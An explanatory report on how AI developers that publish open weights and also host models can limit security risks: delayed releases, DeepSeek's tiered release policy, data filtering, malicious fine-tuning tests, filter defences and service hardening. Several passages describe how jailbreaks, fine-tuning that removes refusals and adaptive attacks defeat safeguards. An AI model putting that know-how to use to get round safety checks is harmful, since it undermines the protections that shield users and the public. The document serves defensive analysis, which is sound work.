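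DeepSeek's safety report on R1 advises developers who use open models in their services to adopt risk controls comparable to DeepSeek's, but this advice is not binding. A host could rebuild much of DeepSeek's filter from the published review instructions, and either add its own keyword list or review every answer at greater cost.

This division of work is reasonable when the deployer is a company with customers and a reputation to protect. It fails when the deployer is a criminal, who has no reason to add a filter. Even careful deployers can't do everything themselves. Experienced hosts ran K2 badly until Moonshot explained how its own API prepared the text, and few companies could retrain a model to resist hijacking. The developer is better placed to correct faults in the weights, the chat template and the instructions for running the model, and the deployer to control who uses it and for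 what.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the law calls "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. A developer can search its own logs for incidents on its hosted service, but it has to rely on hosts, researchers and victims to tell it about incidents involving copies.

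## How can a developer reduce the risks of doing both?

A developer can make published weights less useful for attacking its own service by releasing them late, hosting a different model from the one it publishes, or adding protection that the public can't download. The evidence is strongest for private filters, especially ones that staff update often. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model mainly protects people outside the service, because every downloaded copy includes the change. Traffic floods, stolen passwords and open databases require precautions unrelated to the weights.

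### Releasing the weights later

Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights. A delay like this stops attackers from searching the exact model for jailbreaks, and it gives the developer time to find faults while it can still correct every copy. As Struppek and colleagues point out, the developer can't patch files that other people have already downloaded.

What a developer can fix in twelve days depends on the fault. Staff can correct a chat template or the recommended settings within hours, and such errors caused some of other hosts' trouble with Kimi K2. If a simple trick gets the model to give dangerous help, staff have to retrain it and check that the retraining hasn't damaged anything else, and will probably miss the announced date. There is no public account of Moonshot finding or fixing a serious flaw during the wait.

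Delaying the release of the weights also delays outside scrutiny. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's published test results until the weights appeared. Researchers could query the model through the API from the first day, but those who needed to examine its internal calculations had to wait until the weights were public and could no longer be recalled.

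Weights can leak when a developer shares them early with researchers or hosting companies. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models.

OpenAI tried a much longer delay in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in stages, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had trained and published their own imitation. A competitor's release can end the benefit of a delay early, though an imitation reveals less about a hosted model's weaknesses than that model's own weights would.

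### Keeping the strongest model closed

A developer can publish a smaller model and keep its flagship closed. Alibaba did this when it published Qwen4-35B-A3B but not Qwen4-Max, as did OpenAI when it published gpt-oss but kept its GPT models closed. Attackers then have no exact copy of the flagship as long as its weights stay secret. It is uncertain whether they can use the smaller model as a substitute, because jailbreaks developed on one model sometimes work on a related one and sometimes fail almost completely.

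The developer also gives up most of the savings of an open release, because it has to guard the flagship's weights, watch for distillation and arrange any backup hosts itself.

Releasing a small model's weights while keeping the flagship closed may still be worthwhile for a company with a popular service. The small model attracts programmers and lets organisations with sensitive data run it on their own machines, while the flagship brings in revenue. But if the developer also hosts the small model, as Alibaba does, keeping the flagship closed does not protect customers who use the hosted small model.

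### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding weights

DeepSeek's risk policy, posted on 3 December 2026, sets out when the company will not publish a model. DeepSeek rates each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The rating depends on how the model compares with other companies' models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

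| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
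| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the ethics committee must also approve |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. According to 观察者网, the company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by the setting in which someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. A high rating in any one of the four areas is enough to trigger the stricter conditions.

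The evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do those things, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They have to answer these questions for the weights without the filter layer, since a downloader won't have it. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西.

Because the tiers are relative, a model's rating can fall without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open competitor, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes one that is better still, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

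A reasonable argument for this is that DeepSeek's release gives attackers little if they can already download something better. But each company could make the same argument about the others' releases, and together they could gradually raise the overall risk. The policy partly accounts for this by requiring evaluators to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

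Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek applies the rules. ChinaTechNews reports that the company uses expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, legal, product and operations. Inviting outside experts is optional. The policy does require the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who release them. DeepSeek also promises that each model card, the public description of a model, will give the main results and the reasons for releasing the model.

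The policy lists licence and acceptable-use terms covering the four kinds of harm among its safeguards for open weights, but DeepSeek currently releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't prohibit any particular use.

The policy addresses danger to the public, and none of its four areas covers the security of DeepSeek's own users. DeepSeek could release an L1 model on the API and as a download on the same day, even if the same jailbreaks work on both. The hosted service benefits only indirectly, when DeepSeek withholds an L3 model and attackers have no copy to practise on. DeepSeek would then have to protect that model's weights from theft, which it commits to do in the policy.

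A developer needs to test a model before releasing its weights. For example, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro-0813, the August 2026 version, but the results appeared on 25 November, about three months after the weights became public. Any fault the assessment found was already in copies that DeepSeek couldn't correct.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

A developer can keep a model from learning how to do something harmful, so that a jailbreak can't get the model to explain it. This protects both the hosted version and downloaded copies, and an attacker can't remove the protection the way they can remove a filter.

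Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model failed about twice as many tasks as it would have without the removal, but it was still far better at hacking than the previous model, K3, which had scored 33%. The removal reduced the gain over K3 by about a sixth.

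The small effect is unsurprising because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to program well. The company also built the model on K3 and made most of its changes late in training, so removing material at that point couldn't erase what K3 had already learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

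The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added to a finished model were more than ten times easier to overcome. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an agent with web search could look up some of what its developer had removed. A hosted service therefore still needs a filter.

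Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better for biology than for hacking, because misusing biology requires specialised facts that a model is unlikely to work out from everyday text. The developer also has to choose what to remove before the most expensive part of training starts. If it leaves something dangerous in, it may have to repeat that training.

The method also has drawbacks for honest users. A company that wants an AI agent to test its own network gets a weaker one, whether it uses Moonshot's API or a downloaded copy. The developer could host a more capable version for vetted customers and publish only the trimmed one, but it would then have to maintain two models and guard the stronger one. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so more evidence on these drawbacks may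 soon be available.

### Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

A developer that tests only the model it plans to release will underestimate the risk, because an attacker can train a downloaded copy further. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

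OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. To stop gpt-oss from refusing, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

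Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test is more informative than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting refusals. Its main weakness is that it gives only a lower limit on the danger, because someone may later find a better training method or connect the model to better tools, and the weights will still be available. The test also takes skilled staff and a lot of computation, and a smaller developer may not have OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning.

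The tests weren't designed to assess whether gpt-oss would endanger ChatGPT. A developer could check for this at the same stage by searching for jailbreaks on the weights it plans to publish, then trying them on its hosted models. It wouldn't need to train anything, and it could adjust the hosted model or its filter before attackers had a copy of the weights.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning by an attacker. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, adjusted the original weights so that the attack would fail, and repeated this for many simulated attacks. In their tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

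Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat the safeguards, sometimes just a different random order of the training examples. A defence trained against particular attacks may fail against others, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private. Removing knowledge from the data before training has held up better so far, though O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

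### Making the hosted version different

The developer can give the hosted model extra training that the public version lacks. A jailbreak that an attacker finds on the public version may then fail on the hosted one. Fine-tuned models often inherit their base model's weaknesses, so light extra training gives limited protection against an attacker who looks for jailbreaks likely to survive it. Rearranging the weights before the extra training, as Tan and colleagues did with PGP-Guard, helps more.

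A separate checkpoint makes an open release less useful to customers. Anyone who tests the downloaded weights can't be sure the API will behave the same way, and a company that moves to another host during an outage may get different answers. The developer also has to evaluate two models for every release. Some users may suspect the developer of keeping the better model for itself.

Private filters have fewer of these drawbacks, because the model behind them can stay the same and attackers can test the filters only on the live service. The developer loses part of this advantage if it publishes the reviewing model and its instructions, as DeepSeek did.

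Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check both the question and the answer as the model writes it. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and led the service to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer design increased computation by only about 1%.

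Attackers could still beat these classifiers. In a public contest in February 2025, 339 people tried to get past them, and four got answers to all eight forbidden questions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a harsher test of 12 published defences, including several filters. Attackers who could adapt to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. A developer that keeps a filter private therefore also needs to limit how often someone can probe it.

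Staff can also keep changing the filter, so that what an attacker learned last month may no longer work. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of several types of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. The success rate of similar jailbreaks fell by a factor of more than 240. For jailbreaks that differed more from the examples, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

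A fast response matters more for an open developer, because an attacker may have prepared dozens of jailbreaks on a private copy before using the first one on the hosted service. The developer has to recognise that first attempt in its logs and update the filter before the attacker has used the rest. Frequent changes may also make business customers' products refuse requests that worked the day before. Staff can reduce such failures by first running each new filter on a sample of old, harmless requests.

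### Running the service securely

The remaining precautions matter just as much to a developer that has never published a model. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, which protects against mass jailbreaking, prompts that are expensive to serve, and the return of banned users. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some API customers to show government ID before using its most advanced models, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such checks exclude some legitimate customers, and the developer or its contractor has to keep sensitive documents safe.

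A stolen account gets around identity checks, so the service also needs to detect suspicious logins. According to the privacy policy that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek estimates users' locations from their IP addresses to detect unusual logins. But an attacker can avoid detection by using a VPN server in the victim's country. Requiring a code as well as a password is more reliable but makes every new login slower.

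Request limits are easy to add, but they protect against prompts that use a lot of compute only if they also cap the length of answers and the number of requests running at once. In 2025, DeepSeek told customers in its API documentation that it set no rate limit and would try to serve every request. This policy suits businesses with sudden bursts of work, but it leaves the provider to absorb the load from any attack. A service can start new accounts on low limits and raise them as customers build a payment history.

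Giving each customer a separate cache prevents timing leaks between customers, but the service must then repeat some computation when different customers send the same text, such as a popular document. It can avoid part of this repetition by sharing cached results only for text it wrote itself, such as its standard instructions.

Many services protect themselves against DDoS attacks by hiring a company whose network is large enough to absorb the traffic. The service's public address then leads to that company, which discards obvious junk and passes on the rest. Attackers can bypass the company if they discover the real servers' addresses, so the servers should accept connections only from the company. The company also has to decrypt web requests to check them, which gives it access to users' conversations. A failure at the company can also take the service offline, as on 18 November 2025,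 when a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and many other sites unreachable for hours.

If a developer's servers fail or run out of capacity, it could send some of its traffic to other companies that already run its models. It would need to arrange this in advance, check that their copies work properly, and tell users who will handle their data. This backup is less useful if the hosted checkpoint differs from the public one, so the developer may have to choose between a backup that closely matches its hosted model and a hosted model that is harder to attack.

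Outsiders also need an easy way to report flaws. When Wiz researchers found DeepSeek's exposed database in January 2025, they didn't know whom to tell. Wired reported that they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess, and that the database was closed to outsiders within half an hour. In its December policy, DeepSeek promises to monitor public research on its released models and accept reports through a published contact.

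A contact address costs almost nothing to set up, but someone has to read the messages and act on them. The developer can also pay people to look for faults. After releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new problems in the smaller one. Entrants can do much of the work on their own machines when a model is open, so the contest adds little load to the hosted service.

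The table compares the four groups of measures. Delaying or withholding weights does nothing about the last five threats.

| Threat | Delaying or withholding weights | Changing the model | Separating the hosted version | Running the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks developed on the published weights | A delay helps until release day; withholding helps for longer | Limits what a jailbreak can obtain | Private filters and extra training help | Account bans help |
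| Harmful use of downloaded copies | Withholding prevents it unless someone steals the weights | Helps if the knowledge is hard to restore | No effect | No effect |
| Theft of unpublished weights | Withholding prolongs this risk | No effect | Adds another set of weights to guard | Access controls help |
| Flaws in the serving software | Withholding makes practice harder | No effect | Private settings help slightly | Fast updates help |
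| Prompts designed to waste computation | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits on length and simultaneous answers help |
| Too few servers | Publishing helps by letting others host the model | No effect | Makes other hosts a poorer substitute | Agreements with other hosts help |
| Jailbreaks found by querying the service | No effect | Limits what a jailbreak can obtain | Private filters help | Rate limits and bans help |
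| DDoS attacks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Traffic filtering helps |
| Leaks through caches and traffic patterns | No effect | No effect | No effect | Separate caches and sending tokens in groups help |
| Guessed passwords and stolen API keys | No effect | No effect | No effect | Login checks and spending limits help |
| Databases left open to the internet | No effect | No effect | No effect | Regular scans and a reporting channel help |
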